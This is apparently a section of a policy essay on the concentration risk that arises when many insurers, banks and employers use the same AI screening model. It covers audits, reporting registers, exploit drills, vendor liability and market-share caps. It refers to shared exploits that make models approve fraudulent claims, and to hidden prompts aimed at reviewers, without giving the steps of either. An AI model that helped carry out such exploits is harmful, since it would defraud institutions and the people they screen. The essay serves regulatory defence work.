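### Rules for suppliers and rules for models

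The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks, including those from outside suppliers. Britain's regime for critical third parties lets regulators directly oversee suppliers whose disruption could affect many financial institutions, as Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* explains. The Bank of England has said that some AI model providers could eventually fall under this regime.

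Both sets of rules are better suited to outages and break-ins than to bad judgments. An exploited model keeps running and answers on time, but it approves claims it should reject. A supplier could therefore meet every reliability target while fraudsters used the same exploit on all its customers.

Authorities don't seem eager to write separate rules for AI. BIS's *When machines attack* (2026) reviewed their responses to AI-driven cyberattacks and found that they were mostly strengthening existing requirements, with more emphasis on fast repairs and recovery. This avoids another layer of regulation, but shared screening exploits will then get attention only if supervisors decide that the existing rules cover them.

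The EU's AI Act classes many hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires them to resist outsiders who try to manipulate their results. But a developer has to show this for each system separately, so ten products could each pass while sharing a weakness that the tests missed. The Act does consider reach when deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, and one criterion is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That count doesn't show how many of them use the model to screen people.

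### What a bias audit leaves out

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to elmerdata, an employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates ten business days' notice.

An auditor compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. A tool that selects half of the applicants from every group passes easily. If ten employers use ten unrelated tools like this, an applicant who applies to all of them has about a 0.1% chance of ten rejections. If they share one tool that always gives an applicant the same result, the chance is 50%. The audit can't distinguish these cases because the selection rates are identical. It also can't show whether someone who cheats the tool has gotten past one employer or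 ten, and an audit of past applicants won't normally test for exploits.

Combining results from all employers would not solve this and could also hide bias. Pymetrics' selection rates passed the usual American test for racial disparities across all its positions combined, but Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of the positions they could examine failed it for Black applicants.

Enforcement of the New York law has also been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Better enforcement would improve the bias audits but would not reveal how many employers depend on each model.

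### Finding out who shares a model

The least intrusive remedy is to make institutions report which models they use. According to A-Team Insight, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, suggested in October 2025 that supervisors track the share of AI systems from outside suppliers, keep registers of critical services and monitor incidents at those suppliers. These suggestions were voluntary. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, by elmerdata, reports that the FSB described authorities' monitoring as still at an early stage.

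A register of contracts would not show which vendors build on the same foundation model. A useful report would name the vendor, the foundation model and its version, and estimate how many decisions each model influences. Many institutions would need their vendors' help to complete it. The Bank of England also expects specialised and niche providers to be hard to identify.

The main burden of reporting would be paperwork, but leaked reports could do harm. In the earlier example, a fraudster gained $2,500 by knowing which insurers used the target model. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping the individual reports confidential and publishing only each model's total share of the market. Reports would also become outdated quickly as vendors updated their models.

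### Practising for an exploit and reporting real ones

Even if a regulator knows that forty insurers share a model, it needs a test to find out whether one trick would fool them all. It could run a joint drill in which every insurer receives the same doctored claims. The drill would measure how many insurers approved each claim, how long it took anyone to notice, and how quickly the vendor fixed the flaw. The choice between shared and separate models depends on these measurements.

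Existing exercises come close to this. A British group of firms and authorities set up an AI taskforce in 2024. The taskforce has been preparing scenarios in which criminals use generative AI to get past security and identity checks at many firms. The Bank of England has also suggested future exercises covering the whole financial system. Aldasoro and colleagues want such exercises to include a compromised supplier and attackers who move faster than before.

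A drill takes up investigators' time, and fake claims could contaminate real records if an insurer failed to remove them. Employees might resent unannounced tests, as some NeurIPS reviewers resented hidden prompts. A drill can include only exploits its organisers know about, so a good result might give false confidence. But a drill would still provide evidence researchers lack on how exploits transfer between working products.

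Sharing reports of real exploits costs less, but it depends on institutions' willingness to report. An insurer that reports an exploit mainly helps its competitors and may embarrass itself. In the earlier repair example, an exploit worked about 100 times before the first report. If institutions reported only half of the uses they caught, that number would rise to about 200. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend faster sharing, legal protection for those who share, and arrangements that require participants to give information as well as receive it. They acknowledge that political tensions between countries will limit some exchanges.

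A detailed report of a working exploit can also help cheats who obtain it before every institution has installed the repair. The vendor could receive the full details first, while other institutions get a warning about what the exploit achieves. This secrecy protects customers only if the vendor acts quickly, so it would need a deadline.

Vendors could also pay outsiders to report flaws. Many software companies already do this through bug bounty programmes, but Aldasoro and colleagues note that most of these programmes are cutting payments now that AI can find so many flaws.

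### Making the vendor pay

Liability would give a vendor a reason to care about losses that its customers now bear. If the vendor in the example with ten insurers had to cover all the extra fraud its model attracted, it would owe $288,000 a year with six customers and $392,000 with seven. The seventh customer would add $104,000 to the vendor's costs but pay at most $100,000 for the model, so the vendor would stop at six, which is the best number for the group.

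Real liability would be much less precise. Someone would have to prove that an exploit caused a loss and that the fault lay in the foundation model, not in the vendor's document reader, the insurer's settings or a careless investigator. The Bank of England has noted that it is difficult in practice to establish who is liable for an AI model's decisions. British authorities and firms have been working on guidance that divides responsibility for managing AI between suppliers and their customers, which might make some of these disputes easier to settle.

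An insurer that could recover every loss from its vendor would have little reason to check claims itself. Having the insurer bear part of each loss could avoid this, but it would weaken the vendor's incentive to limit its reach. Heavy liability might also drive out small vendors that couldn't afford a large payout, leaving the market more concentrated. And a vendor facing claims from all its customers might hesitate to admit an exploit, which would undermine the sharing of reports.

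### Limiting a model's share of the market

A regulator could instead cap the share of institutions that use any one model, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems in 2003. A cap of 60% would produce the best result for the ten insurers. But to choose that cap, the regulator would have to know how much extra fraud each newcomer attracts. If the true figure were $5,000 rather than $8,000, all ten should share the model, and the cap would reduce their total gain from $500,000 to $420,000.

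A cap on vendors would be easy to enforce but might achieve little, since customers could move to another product built on the same foundation model. A cap on foundation models would address the dependence more directly, but someone would have to decide which institutions must use a model they consider worse. If existing customers could keep their current model, the burden would fall mostly on newer and smaller institutions, which may be the least able to defend a less popular model.

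If the leading models share an exploit, a cap has all these drawbacks and doesn't stop the exploit. Schneier's doubts about having only a few alternatives are also a reason against requiring variety, as are Hedden and Raghavan's doubts about whether polyculture reduces gaming.

The Bank of England's 2025 paper does not propose a cap, but it acknowledges that greater reliance on common models or providers may require different forms of oversight. A regulator could start with a milder measure, such as requiring an institution that adopts an already dominant model to add an independent check or audit more of its decisions. The institution would then pay for some of the risk it creates for others, but it could still choose the shared model if the savings were large enough.
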